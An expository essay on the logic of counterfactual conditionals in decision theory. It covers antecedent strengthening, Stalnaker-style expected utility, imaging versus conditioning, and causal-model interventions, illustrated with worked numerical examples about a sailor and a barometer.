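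This defence is of limited use in deliberation, because people usually choose without knowing what would happen. If an agent is consistent, a valid inference from one premise never leads her to a conclusion less probable than that premise, but a reasonable inference can. A host might be 95% confident that her party would be lively if she invited Otto, and almost certain that it would be dreary if she invited Otto and Anna came. She cannot then be equally confident that it would be lively if she invited Otto and Anna came.

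### What the dispute changes for a chooser

Suppose the host values a lively party at 10, a dreary one at 0, and a quiet evening without Otto at 6. She is 95% confident that if Otto came, Anna would stay at home and the party would be lively. If Anna came too, it would be dreary. If the host weights each outcome by her credence that it would result, inviting Otto is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. That is more than the 6 she assigns to a quiet evening, so she should invite him.

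On Moss's account, the host's credence that the party would be lively is still 95% after somebody mentions that Anna might come, though she should perhaps stop saying so flatly. On von Fintel's account, the remark expands the horizon to include worlds where Otto and Anna both come, so "if I invited Otto, the party would be lively" is certainly false. "If I invited Otto, the party would be dreary" is also false unless Anna really would come, so the host's credence in it is at most 5%. If she uses these credences as weights, inviting Otto is worth 0, and she should spend a quiet evening without him.

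This is clearly bad advice. The host has learned nothing, and her weights for the outcomes of inviting Otto no longer add up to one. According to the notice of a later talk, ILLC's *7 February 2023, EXPRESS-Philmath Seminar, Sarah Moss* (2023), Moss makes a related objection that existing strict accounts do not fit our judgments about how probable counterfactuals are. Von Fintel could reply that he was describing English and that nobody has to deliberate with the horizon a conversation has produced. That seems right, but then the decision theorist must say which conditional the host should use.

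The problem arises even if nobody adds anything to an antecedent. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines someone standing on a building with no safety net below. A companion says that if she jumped, she would die. She replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net and she would survive. Neither seems to have said anything false. The companion holds fixed that there is no net, while she holds fixed that she does not want to die.

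If she is deciding whether to jump, she should rely on her companion's conditional. Her own may be perfectly good English, but it would be a terrible reason to jump. The two conditionals have the same antecedent but describe opposite outcomes, so she can use at most one meaning of "if I jumped" to weight the outcomes of her choice.

*Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* (Bacon 2020) presents a theory of conditionals that allows for this variety. A single selection function picks a world where the antecedent is true, and the context limits which worlds it can pick from. For an indicative conditional, these are usually the worlds compatible with the speaker's evidence. For a counterfactual, they might be worlds that match ours up to a certain time and then develop in the ways the laws of nature make most likely. If that time is just before the jump, these worlds contain no net, and the companion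 is right.

Philosophers sometimes use the term "conditionals of deliberation" for the conditionals a person should use in deciding what to do. On one proposal, this is the kind of conditional for which the value of an act is the value of what would happen if one performed it. If this is right, judgments about which English sentences sound true are only indirect evidence about its logic. A Sobel sequence in ordinary English would not show that strengthening the antecedent fails for the conditional of deliberation, nor would a reversed sequence show that it is valid.

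An example from Bacon supports separating the two kinds of evidence. "If I went to the beach, I would have a good time" sounds true, but "If I went to the beach, or went there and a shark attacked me, I would have a good time" sounds false. Yet the antecedents are logically equivalent, since anyone who goes to the beach and is attacked by a shark has gone to the beach. If we relied on how these sentences sound, we would value the same act less under the second description. Bacon thinks that we should not value logically equivalent things differently, and that the second sentence sounds false because it draws attention to sharks. This is surely the right response when the question is how to choose, whatever the best account of the English sentences is.

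Bacon imagines two balls balanced at opposite ends of a half-pipe, with a buzzer that sounds if ball A leaves its place while ball B is still in position. If A toppled, it would roll across and knock B over, and the buzzer would sound. But if A and B toppled, it seems that they would set off together and the buzzer would stay silent. Taken at face value, this is a counterexample to cautious monotonicity, and Bacon is inclined to accept it. He recognizes that defenders of the closest-worlds account can attribute the apparent failure to a change of context instead.

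Suppose someone can push A and wants to hear the buzzer. She should push it, because B will fall only afterwards. Pushing both balls at once is a different act with a different result. We can reach both verdicts without deciding whether "if A and B toppled" should cover the case where A knocks B over. The value of her options determines which conditional with "if I pushed A" she needs, but not which principles govern longer antecedents that do not describe an option.

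A more serious objection is that several conditionals could have the required connection with value. In Bacon's theory, a rational agent's initial credence in the basic conditional "if A, then C" equals her credence in C given A. If we use these credences as weights, the calculation ranks acts as evidential decision theory does. Keith DeRose has argued that the conditionals of deliberation are indicatives. *The Material Conditional Is Sufficient to Model Deliberation* agrees with him and argues that even the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true, is enough.

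The roof case does not rule out indicatives. The woman can see that there is no net, so she should also be confident that if she does jump, she will die. To choose between an indicative and a counterfactual, we would need a case where an act is a sign of something good but does not cause it, and to know already how the agent should choose. We cannot learn this from the connection with value, because causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what makes an act valuable. A causal decision theorist therefore needs another way to specify the conditional, for example by stating which facts the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that she acts.

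## Expected utility computed from counterfactuals

In a letter to Lewis in 1972, Stalnaker suggested computing the expected utility of an act from the probabilities of conditionals. He was responding to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea and made it public. The formula is:

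U(A) = Σ P(A □→ w) · V(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. V(w) is how good the agent considers w, and P(A □→ w) is her credence that w is the world that would result if she did A. Grouping worlds she considers equally good into a single outcome doesn't change the total.

Suppose a sailor is deciding whether to take her boat out this afternoon. Her credence that there will be a storm is 0.2, and nothing she does affects the weather. She values sailing in calm weather at 10, sailing in a storm at −30, and staying ashore at 0 whatever the weather. Then U(sail) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. Since staying ashore is worth 0, she should sail.

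### Weights that add up to one

The sailor's weights, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to one because she assumes that exactly one of the two outcomes would result if she sailed. Conditional excluded middle supports this assumption. On Stalnaker's account, the selection function picks a single world for each act, so exactly one claim of the form "w would result" is true of that act.

Without the principle, the formula can give absurd advice. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone who offers to sell you, for $100, a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you bought it, you would lose $99 or $100. But Lewis held that in such cases it is false that the coin would land heads if you bought the ticket, and also false that it would land tails. If you are certain of this, your credence in each conditional is zero, so both outcomes have zero weight. Buying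 the ticket is then worth 0, the same as refusing it. Likewise, a free ticket that paid $1 million on heads would be worth nothing.

Gallow adds that conditional excluded middle may not be enough. Stalnaker can hold that one of the two conditionals about the coin is true although nothing settles which. If you give no credence to unsettled claims, both weights are still zero. Gallow therefore states a stronger requirement, counterfactual determinacy, which says that there is always a particular outcome that would result from each available act. But one could instead hold that unsettled claims can deserve some credence. Someone who makes the usual judgment about the unflipped coin seems to give 50% credence to each of two such claims, and the formula can use those credences as weights.

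Theorists who reject conditional excluded middle need another source for the weights on outcomes. Lewis used the objective chances that the outcomes would have if the agent acted. James Joyce objected that there may be no such chances. For example, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she might become a dentist, but nothing about the actual world seems to fix what the chance of that would be.

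Joyce and Sobel instead used an imaging function. For each starting world and each act, this function spreads one unit of probability over the worlds where the agent performs the act. For example, it might give half to worlds where the coin lands heads and half to worlds where it lands tails. The agent then averages these distributions, weighting each by her credence in the starting world. The resulting probabilities always add up to one. If the function always gives the whole unit to a single world, the calculation is the same as Stalnaker's.

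### Whether the formula is causal

The formula does not mention causes. In 2023 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that it belongs to a "counterfactual decision theory" that is different from causal decision theory and better than it. Gallow replies that this theory is the most popular version of causal decision theory. He argues that the founders of causal decision theory all accepted counterfactual formulations, although Skyrms wanted to define the counterfactuals in terms of chances and of factors outside the agent's influence.

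In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and somebody else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the other one aside and break the window. The formula rightly favours doing nothing, because the window will break either way and throwing takes some effort. A theory that ranks acts by how likely they are to cause good results seems to favour throwing, because your throw would cause the window to break.

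Hedden grants that existing versions of causal decision theory also favour doing nothing, but he thinks that in doing so they depart from their guiding idea. Gallow answers by distinguishing two causal relations. Token causation holds between particular events, such as your throw and the breaking of the window, and it matters for deciding whom to blame. Causal influence concerns whether one thing makes a difference to another. Whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. According to Gallow, the "causal" in "causal decision theory" refers to influence, although the founders sometimes wrote as if they meant token causation.

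In another case, dinner is already made, and you care only about whether it includes cake or jello and whether you go for a walk. You like walking, but a walk does not cause itself, so Hedden suggests that causal decision theory would ignore its value. Gallow replies that the theory assigns values to whole outcomes, which include the act. If a walk and cake each add 2 to an outcome's value, and cake and jello are equally likely, then walking is worth 3 and staying home is worth 1.

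In Hedden's last case, you choose between two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic. Each bet pays $11 if Q is true, but bet A costs $10 and bet B costs $1. Hedden argues that causal decision theory recommends B, because you cannot control the laws or the initial state, and B is $9 better whether or not Q is true. He thinks this is bad advice, because you can be almost certain that you will win if you take A and lose if you take B.

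Gallow's reply concerns which facts one can add to an act. If Q is true, the laws and the initial state entail that you take bet A, so you do take it. "I take bet B and Q is true" is therefore impossible and has no value to compare with that of taking A when Q is true. What you would get by taking A depends on whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had chosen otherwise. But a causal decision theorist and Hedden can use the same counterfactuals to work this out, and they will then give the same advice.

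Gallow has the stronger case in this exchange, and the remaining dispute is mostly about a name. But the exchange shows that the formula is causal only to the extent that its counterfactuals are. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's theory agrees with evidential decision theory on a plausible interpretation of Newcomb's problem. To avoid this agreement, Gallow requires counterfactuals that hold fixed everything except the agent's choice and what it influences.

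Sobel tried to build causation into the conditional itself by requiring that the act would cause any consequent that is not already true. Schwarz objects that the weights may then add up to less than one. Suppose the sailor will stay ashore, and consider the whole world that would result if she sailed. Much of what happens in that world, including everything before this afternoon, is not an effect of her sailing, so it seems false that she would cause the whole world to be that way. If so, "if I sailed, w would result" is true only if she actually sails and w is the actual world.

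On this reading, the expected utility of an act counts only the worlds where the agent performs it. Schwarz gives the example of someone who can take either $0.50 or $1.00 and is 90% confident that she will take the $0.50. Taking the $0.50 then scores 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, and taking the dollar scores only 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.10. The advice also depends on where she puts the zero of her utility scale, which is an arbitrary choice and should not matter. If she counts the dollar as 0 and the fifty cents as −0.50, taking the dollar scores 0 and taking the fifty cents scores −0.45, so the advice is now to take the dollar.

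Schwarz doubts that Sobel intended anything so strange, but he argues that every version of the causal restriction is either redundant or distorts expected utility. If the restriction never makes an ordinary counterfactual about a whole world false, Sobel's theory is the same as Stalnaker's. If it sometimes does, and the agent takes such cases seriously, her weights add up to less than one and pull the act's expected utility towards 0. For example, someone who cares only about doing A, and values every world where she does it at 1, should value A at 1, but the restriction would give A a lower value. Applying the restriction to outcomes instead of worlds does not help. A person who cares about speaking the truth for its own sake would then have to ignore this concern, because his utterance does not cause itself to be true.

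### Why the conditional has to be non-monotonic

If the formula uses a selection function that is defined for every possible antecedent, antecedent strengthening cannot be valid. The argument has four steps:

1. Let w* be the world f(A, w), and let C be the claim that things are exactly as they are in w*. Then A □→ C is true at w.
2. If strengthening is valid, (A ∧ F) □→ C is also true at w. So if A ∧ F is possible, f(A ∧ F, w) is also w*.
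3. Let ⊤ be a claim that is true in every world, such as "either I sail or I do not". Since ⊤ is true at w, Stalnaker's third condition implies that f(⊤, w) = w.
4. A is logically equivalent to ⊤ ∧ A, so both have the same selected world. By step 2, f(A, w) = f(⊤ ∧ A, w) = f(⊤, w) = w.

The world that would result from any act would therefore be the actual world, whichever world that is. The expected utility of every act would be Σ P(w) · V(w), which is how good the agent expects things to be before she considers any particular act. Sailing, staying ashore and setting fire to the boat would all have the same expected utility.

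No selection function can meet all these demands. If the sailor stays ashore in w, then f(sail, w) = w is a world where she does not sail, but Stalnaker's first condition requires a world where she does. Anyone who uses the formula with a function that meets Stalnaker's conditions must therefore accept that adding facts to an antecedent can reverse a conditional. This behaviour, which seemed to threaten the theory, allows different acts to have different consequences.

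A defender of the strict conditional can reject the first step, because the range of worlds usually contains many where A is true, so there is no single world w* that would result. But then the formula has no usable weights, much as happened with the host once her range included worlds where Anna came. If the range contains both calm and stormy worlds where the sailor takes the boat out, every weight is zero.

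The defender could instead narrow the range so that it contains exactly one world where she sails and one where she stays ashore. The formula then works for these two acts, and strengthening is still valid. But suppose the weather is calm in the one world where she sails. The range then contains no world where she sails in a storm, so "if I sailed and there was a storm, w would result" is vacuously true for every w. The sailor is 80% confident that this is her situation, so if she calculated the expected utility of sailing in a storm, every world would get a weight of at least 0.8, and the weights would add up to far more than one. She could use this conditional to choose between sailing and staying ashore, but not to evaluate sailing in a storm.

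A better proposal keeps a wide range and spreads probability over the worlds in it, as Joyce and Sobel do with their imaging functions. If she gets wet in every world in the range where she sails, she also gets wet in every one where she sails in a storm. Strengthening is therefore valid for what would *certainly* happen. But adding the storm can still change the weights. If calm worlds have 80% of the probability of the sailing worlds, sailing is worth 2, but sailing in a storm is worth −30. Expected utilities computed from a strict conditional with separate weights are thus just as sensitive to added facts.

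### What an added fact does to the total

The selection function lets us compute exactly how much an added fact matters. A □→ w′ is true in just those worlds w for which f(A, w) = w′. We can therefore rewrite the formula as a sum over the ways things might actually be:

U(A) = Σ P(w) · V(f(A, w))

That is, for each world that might be actual, we find the world that would result from the act, and we weight its value by the agent's credence in the starting world. If A ∧ F is possible, we can do the same for the longer antecedent and subtract:

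U(A) − U(A ∧ F) = Σ P(w) · [V(f(A, w)) − V(f(A ∧ F, w))]

Many of these terms are zero. In worlds where A □→ F is true, A and A ∧ F have the same selected world by cautious monotonicity, so the two values cancel. Only the worlds where A □→ F is false contribute to the sum. By conditional excluded middle, these are the worlds where A □→ ¬F is true, meaning that F would be false if the agent did A.

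In each of these worlds, the difference in value cannot be greater than the distance between the best and worst values that V assigns. Adding F can therefore raise or lower the expected utility of A by at most:

P(A □→ ¬F) × (highest value − lowest value)

In the sailor's case, let F be the claim that there is a storm this afternoon. She cannot influence the weather, so "if she sailed, there would be a storm" is true if and only if F is true.

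| Actual weather | Credence | Value if she sailed | Value if she sailed and there was a storm | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.8 | 10 | −30 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 |
| Storm | 0.2 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | | **2** | **−30** | **32** |

With the storm added, the expected utility of sailing falls from 2 to −30. Staying ashore is still worth 0, so it now ranks first. The change of 32 is the largest the bound allows (0.8 × 40), because the added storm replaces the best outcome with the worst in every calm world.

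The two scores are consistent because they have different antecedents. The first, 2, is what it would be worth to sail, given how uncertain the weather is. The second, −30, is what it would be worth to sail if there were also a storm. Both come from the same credences and values, and the calculation that gives 2 already includes the −30 at its proper weight. The −30 measures how bad the trip could be, but if the sailor can decide only whether to sail, and not whether there is a storm, the first score is the one relevant to her decision.

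The bound also shows when adding a fact barely changes an act's value. Suppose all outcomes have values between −30 and 10, and the sailor is 99% confident that the lighthouse would be working if she sailed. Adding "and the lighthouse is working" can change the value of sailing by at most 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so it stays between 1.6 and 2.4. If she is equally confident that the lighthouse would be working if she stayed ashore, adding the same fact to that act leaves its value between −0.4 and 0.4, so sailing still ranks first. In general, adding a fact to two acts cannot reverse their order if their values differ by more than the sum of their two bounds.

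The bound also depends on how much is at stake, so high probability alone is not enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a ship would run the sailor down, which she values at −1,000, and that otherwise the trip is worth 2 on average, as before. Sailing is then worth 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −8.02, and she should stay ashore. If she adds the assumption "and no ship hits me", which is 99% likely, the calculation gives 2 again, because it leaves out her only reason to stay ashore. An agent who assumes whatever is very likely can therefore make serious mistakes about rare disasters.

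### Which logical principles a chooser needs

Even if a chooser can do without strengthening, she may need other principles about conditionals. Bacon pairs three such principles, Identity, Modus Ponens and Disjunction, with principles about preference. Using the formula for U(A), we can state such pairs as follows, where A ∨ B means "A or B".

| Principle | For the conditional | For the value of acts |
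|---|---|---|
| Identity | A □→ A | If every world where A is true has the same value, A has that value too. |
| Modus Ponens | From A and A □→ C, infer C | If the agent is certain that A is true, the value of A is how good she expects things to be. |
| Disjunction | From A □→ C and B □→ C, infer (A ∨ B) □→ C | If the agent knows exactly what the actual world is like, the value of A ∨ B is not above both that of A and that of B, nor below both. |

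To see why Identity matters, suppose it fails in some world w, so that the world selected for A is one where A is false. An agent who is certain that w is actual, and who values worlds where A is true at 1 and all others at 0, would give A the value 0, although doing A is all she cares about. Sobel's causal conditional has a similar fault. If the sailor in fact stays ashore, "if I sailed, I would sail" is false on his definition, because sailing does not cause itself.

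If Modus Ponens failed for counterfactuals, someone certain that she would sail could evaluate sailing by a world other than the one she expects to live in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, most theorists accept the principle for logically simple counterfactuals. For example, from "If George were caught, he would face years in prison" and "George is caught", it follows that he will face years in prison. Complications arise when the consequent is itself a counterfactual.

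Disjunction requires the world selected for A ∨ B to be the one selected for A or the one selected for B. Otherwise, doing one of two good things could lead to a terrible world that neither would lead to by itself. We need the restriction to an agent who knows what the actual world is like. Suppose a walker does not know which of two paths is blocked, but knows that if she took one of them, it would be the blocked one. An open path is worth 10 to her and a blocked one 0. She values the left path and the right path at 5 each, because each is equally likely to be open or blocked. But she values "the left path or the right path" at 0, since she would take the blocked path whichever one it is.

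Strengthening also has a counterpart for value. If strengthening were valid for a selection function, A and A ∧ F would have to be equally valuable whenever A ∧ F is possible. The sailor would have to value sailing in a storm as much as sailing in calm weather, since both are ways of sailing. This is an implausible requirement on rational preference. The other three principles are much more plausible, and they allow an added fact to change an option's value.

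### Conditional probabilities reverse too

Giving up counterfactuals and using evidential decision theory might avoid the difficulty. Its formula replaces P(A □→ w) with the conditional probability P(w | A), the agent's credence in w given that she does A. Gibbard and Harper called the result the "value" of an act, as opposed to its "utility". Value measures how welcome it would be to learn that the agent had performed the act.

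Whether the sailor sails is no evidence about the weather, so the two formulas agree in her case. Given that she sails, the probability of a storm is 0.2 and the expected utility of sailing is 2. Adding a storm to the condition raises that probability to 1 and lowers the expected utility to −30.

The effect of an added fact even has a similar form. If E(A) is the evidential value of A, then:

E(A) − E(A ∧ F) = P(¬F | A) × [E(A ∧ ¬F) − E(A ∧ F)]

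For the sailor, this is 0.8 × [10 − (−30)] = 32, as before. Adding F makes no difference if the agent is certain of F given A. Otherwise, the change is at most P(¬F | A) times the difference between the highest and lowest values. This bound uses the credence that F is false given A in place of the credence that F would be false if A were true.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how an evidential reasoner could go badly wrong by adding facts. A student thinks that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he concludes that he should not study. Suppose that passing adds 10 to his utility, studying subtracts 1, and he has a 90% chance of passing if he studies but only a 30% chance if he does not. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. But if he adds "and I pass" to both acts, the values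 become 9 and 10, and if he adds "and I fail" instead, they become −1 and 0. Each addition makes studying look worse than not studying, although one of the two added claims must be true.

The student goes wrong because his chance of passing depends on whether he studies, and adding the result to the description of both acts hides the benefit of studying. Evidential and causal decision theorists can both advise him to leave the result out of these descriptions and let it affect the decision through the weights.

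## Supposing a fact, learning it and bringing it about

The student does not yet know his exam result when he decides whether to study, but an agent often knows relevant facts when she chooses and should take them into account. She might suppose a fact F, which means adding it to the antecedent and calculating U(A ∧ F). She might instead learn F, update her credences, and calculate the expected utility of A alone, which we write as U_F(A). Or she might make F true herself while doing A. These three operations are easy to confuse, and they can lead to opposite advice.

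### A barometer on the boat

Suppose the sailor owns a perfect barometer, which reads low if there will be a storm this afternoon and high if not. Air pressure determines both the reading and the weather, and the barometer affects neither the pressure nor the weather. Before she looks at it, her credence that it reads low is 0.2, the same as her credence in a storm.

If she looks and sees a low reading, she becomes certain of a storm. Sailing is then worth −30 and staying ashore is still worth 0, so she should stay.

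Now suppose she has not looked, and asks what would happen if she sailed and the barometer read low. If the afternoon will in fact be calm, the barometer reads high, so she has to imagine it reading low. She could reason that the pressure must then have been low and that a storm would follow. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which lets the past differ to explain how the antecedent came true. Without backtracking, the pressure and the weather stay as they are, and the barometer is wrong. Her credence that she would meet a storm is still 0.2, and sailing is still worth 2.

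She would get the same answer if she planned to push the needle to "low" with her finger, since this would not cause a storm.

| What she does with the low reading | Credence in a storm if she sails | Value of sailing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns it | 1 | −30 | Stay |
| Supposes it, with backtracking | 1 | −30 | Stay |
| Supposes it, without backtracking | 0.2 | 2 | Sail |
| Sets it by hand | 0.2 | 2 | Sail |

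A sailor who has seen the low reading should therefore update her credences on it and then suppose only that she sails. If she instead adds the reading to a non-backtracking antecedent, she will sail into a storm that she knows is coming.

Learning that the barometer reads low reverses the advice to sail, but there is nothing wrong with this. Before she looks, the value of sailing is the probability-weighted average of its values after each possible reading, 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. If she can look before deciding, she should, because sailing only if the barometer reads high is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 2.

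### When supposing and learning agree

We can work out exactly how supposing and learning differ when F is act-independent, meaning that it would be as it is whichever of the available acts the agent performed. The derivation starts from the formula for the longer antecedent:

U(A ∧ F) = Σ P(w) · V(f(A ∧ F, w))

1. Divide the worlds w into those where F is true and those where it is false.
2. If F is true at w, it would still be true if the agent did A, so A □→ F is true. By cautious monotonicity, f(A ∧ F, w) is the same world as f(A, w).
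3. The worlds where F is true therefore contribute P(F) times the expected utility of A calculated with credences conditional on F. This is P(F) · U_F(A).
4. The worlds where F is false contribute P(¬F) times the average value of f(A ∧ F, w) across them.

Adding the two parts gives:

U(A ∧ F) = P(F) · U_F(A) + P(¬F) · E[V(f(A ∧ F, w)) | ¬F]

Here E[… | ¬F] is the average over worlds where F is false, weighted by the agent's credences given ¬F. For the barometer, this average is 10, because a false low reading does no harm on a calm day. So U(A ∧ F) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, although U_F(A) = −30.

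Supposing F and learning F give an act A the same value if the agent is already certain of F, or if the average over the worlds where F is false equals U_F(A). The second condition holds for the storm. On a calm day, the closest world where she sails in a storm has the value −30, which is also the value of sailing once she learns that a storm is coming. She cares about the storm directly but about the reading only as evidence of a storm, and the reading stops being evidence when she imagines it changing while the weather stays the same.

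### Conditioning and imaging

The rule for learning is conditioning. The agent gives zero credence to every world where F is false and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. The rule for supposing without backtracking is imaging, as in Joyce's and Sobel's theories. In the simplest version, which Lewis introduced in 1976, each world where F is false passes its whole probability to the closest world where F is true. The two rules treat the barometer as follows:

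| World | Credence before | After conditioning on "low" | After imaging on "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, reads low | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Calm, reads high | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, reads low | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Imaging can give probability to a world that the agent had ruled out, such as one where her perfect barometer is wrong. Conditioning cannot.

The distinction between them does not quite match the distinction between supposing and learning, because there is more than one way to suppose. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, uses Joyce's terms for two kinds of supposition. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" rests on matter-of-fact supposition, which Joyce represents by conditioning. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" rests on subjunctive supposition, which Joyce represents by imaging. According to Arló Costa, most causal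 decision theorists think that deliberation requires the subjunctive kind.

Matter-of-fact supposition keeps whatever the supposer is certain of. If the sailor supposes in this way that the barometer reads low, she remains certain that it is accurate and infers that there will be a storm. If she is certain that somebody killed Kennedy, she can't coherently suppose as a matter of fact that nobody did, although she can ask what would have happened if nobody had. This kind of supposition is still not quite learning because, as Arló Costa points out, people sometimes reject a piece of evidence, but nobody can suppose something and reject it for the purposes of that supposition.

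Imaging still needs a standard of closeness that rules out backtracking. Lewis proposed one in 1979, and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016) summarizes it. The most important criterion is avoiding large and widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is matching the actual world exactly over as large a region of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small, local violations of law. On this standard, a world where the barometer briefly malfunctions is closer than one where the laws hold throughout but the weather has a different history.

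Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he could not mention causes in his standard. The philosopher James Woodward objects that non-backtracking similarity is most naturally understood in causal terms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl similarly objects that selection functions are too general to represent causal knowledge, because their definition does not require them to respect the order of time or the difference between cause and effect. Causal models, which Pearl did much to develop, start with causes instead.

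### Causal models and interventions

A causal model contains background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and further variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of others. A model is acyclic if no variable depends on itself, either directly or through a chain of other variables. In an acyclic model, the background variables settle the values of all the rest. A model of the sailor's situation could have air pressure and her inclination to sail as background variables, with these equations:

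- Weather = storm if the pressure is low, and calm otherwise.
- Reading = low if the pressure is low, and high otherwise.
- Trip = sail if she is inclined to, and stay ashore otherwise.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and keeps the other equations. We then solve the model again. To evaluate sailing with a low reading, we replace the equations for the trip and the reading. The equation for the weather remains, so there is a storm only if the pressure is low. The reading no longer depends on the pressure, so a low reading is no longer evidence that the pressure is low.

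Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that interventions in acyclic models are a case of imaging. For each setting of the background variables, the original and altered models each have one solution. The intervention moves all the probability of the original model's solution to the altered model's solution, as if a selection function had picked that solution as the closest world where X = x.

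He also proves that the same probabilities result from conditioning, if the agent conditions on enough. The sailor should condition on the claim that the reading is low and everything else is as it would be if an intervention had made it low. This leaves her credence in a storm at 0.2. Huber makes the calculation possible by giving some prior probability to worlds that violate the model's equations, such as those where the barometer is wrong. He concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory, in which the agent's evidence includes the fact that she brings about her act herself.

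Even with this result, the distinction between learning and setting matters, because the sailor still has to know whether to condition on "the reading is low" or on "someone has forced the reading to low". The equality also requires that her credences about the background variables stay the same when she learns of the intervention. Suppose her knee aches when the pressure is low, and she rarely feels like sailing when it aches. The news that she has sailed is then evidence of good weather, unless she regards her choice as cut off from its usual causes. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether she should regard it this way.

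Some suppositions are not imagined interventions. We can suppose that the barometer reads low and backtrack to the conclusion that a storm would be coming, but no intervention on the barometer corresponds to that supposition. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of counterfactuals that does not require interventions, and treats counterfactuals and interventions as independent concepts.

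A single question can also involve both learning and setting. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a patient who took an aspirin and lost her headache. To find out whether the headache would have gone if she had not taken it, we first use what happened to update our credences about the background variables, such as how severe the headache was. We then set the aspirin variable to "not taken" and solve the model again. Similarly, the sailor learns the barometer reading and then works out what would happen if she set the trip to "sail".

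### Setting a variable to the value it would have anyway

Cautious monotonicity has a counterpart for interventions. David Galles and Pearl called it composition in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). Let Y_x(u) be the value that the variable Y would have after do(X = x) if the background variables had the values u. Then:

If W_x(u) = w, then Y_{x,w}(u) = Y_x(u).

If do(X = x) would give W the value w, the axiom implies that also setting W to w changes nothing else. When the pressure is low, the barometer would read low if the sailor went out, so also forcing it to read low would change nothing. The axiom does not apply to forcing a low reading when the pressure is high, because the barometer would otherwise have read high.

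The proof for acyclic models is short. Suppose that W = w in the model's solution after do(X = x). If we then replace the equation for W with W = w, the old solution satisfies the new equation and all the others, which have not changed. Since an acyclic model has only one solution for each setting of the background variables, the old solution is also the solution of the new model.

*From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) records that Galles and Pearl also stated a version that works in both directions. If W would have the value w after do(X = x), then Y would have a given value after do(X = x) if and only if it would have that value after setting both X = x and W = w. So the extra setting neither removes nor adds consequences, just as we found for facts that would hold anyway.

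Galles and Pearl proved that composition and effectiveness are complete for acyclic models, meaning that every general law about such interventions follows from these two axioms. Effectiveness, which corresponds to Identity, is the axiom that a variable set to a value has that value. Both axioms also hold in Lewis's closest-worlds account. In the acyclic case, then, causal models place no restrictions on the logic of these counterfactuals beyond those Lewis accepted, but they do specify which worlds count as close.

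Composition can fail if the act of setting a variable has effects of its own. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, note that fixing a variable in a computer simulation may change how the simulation behaves, even if the variable already had that value. Similarly, if the sailor has to stand below deck with her finger on the barometer's needle, she will sail badly even on a day when the barometer would have read low anyway. In that case she should treat holding the needle as an act with its own consequences.

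A subtler difficulty is that an intervention deletes an equation even when it leaves every value as it was. Suppose two riflemen, X and Y, each shoot a prisoner if and only if their colonel gives the order, and either shot is enough to kill. The colonel gives the order, both men fire and the prisoner dies. To evaluate "if X fired, then if the colonel had not given the order, the prisoner would have died", we set X to "fires" and then set the order to "not given". X still fires, because we have deleted the equation that made his firing depend on the order, so the prisoner dies and the sentence is true. Since X did fire, Modus Ponens would let us conclude that if the colonel had not given the order, the prisoner would have died. But this is false, because neither man would have fired without the order.

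Stern credits Briggs with showing that Modus Ponens fails when we extend causal models to nested counterfactuals in this way. The failure does not affect the formula for U(A), where the consequents describe outcomes and contain no further counterfactuals. But adding known facts to an antecedent by setting them can give wrong answers to later questions, even if it makes no difference to the immediate one.

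### Antecedents that do not determine an intervention

The usual definition of do(X = x) covers only antecedents that set one or more variables to specific values. Everyday antecedents are often less specific. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* quotes Einstein's remark that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. To make Einstein "not a physicist", we must give him some other occupation or none, and the antecedent does not specify which.

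Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion proposed that such a counterfactual is true only if, once we set aside the facts that conflict with its antecedent, its consequent follows however the antecedent comes true. They supported this with an experiment about a light that is on when two switches are in the same position. Both switches are currently up. Most participants accepted that the light would be off if switch A or switch B were not up. But most did not accept that it would be off if the switches were not both up, presumably because both might then be down.

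Lassiter argues that this requirement is too strict. At a concert with 90,000 people, it seems true that if not all of them had come, a lot of people would still have been there. Yet "not all of them came" would also be true if nobody had come. Similarly, if ten riflemen had orders to shoot a prisoner and not all of them had fired, the prisoner would still have died, although all ten rifles could have jammed.

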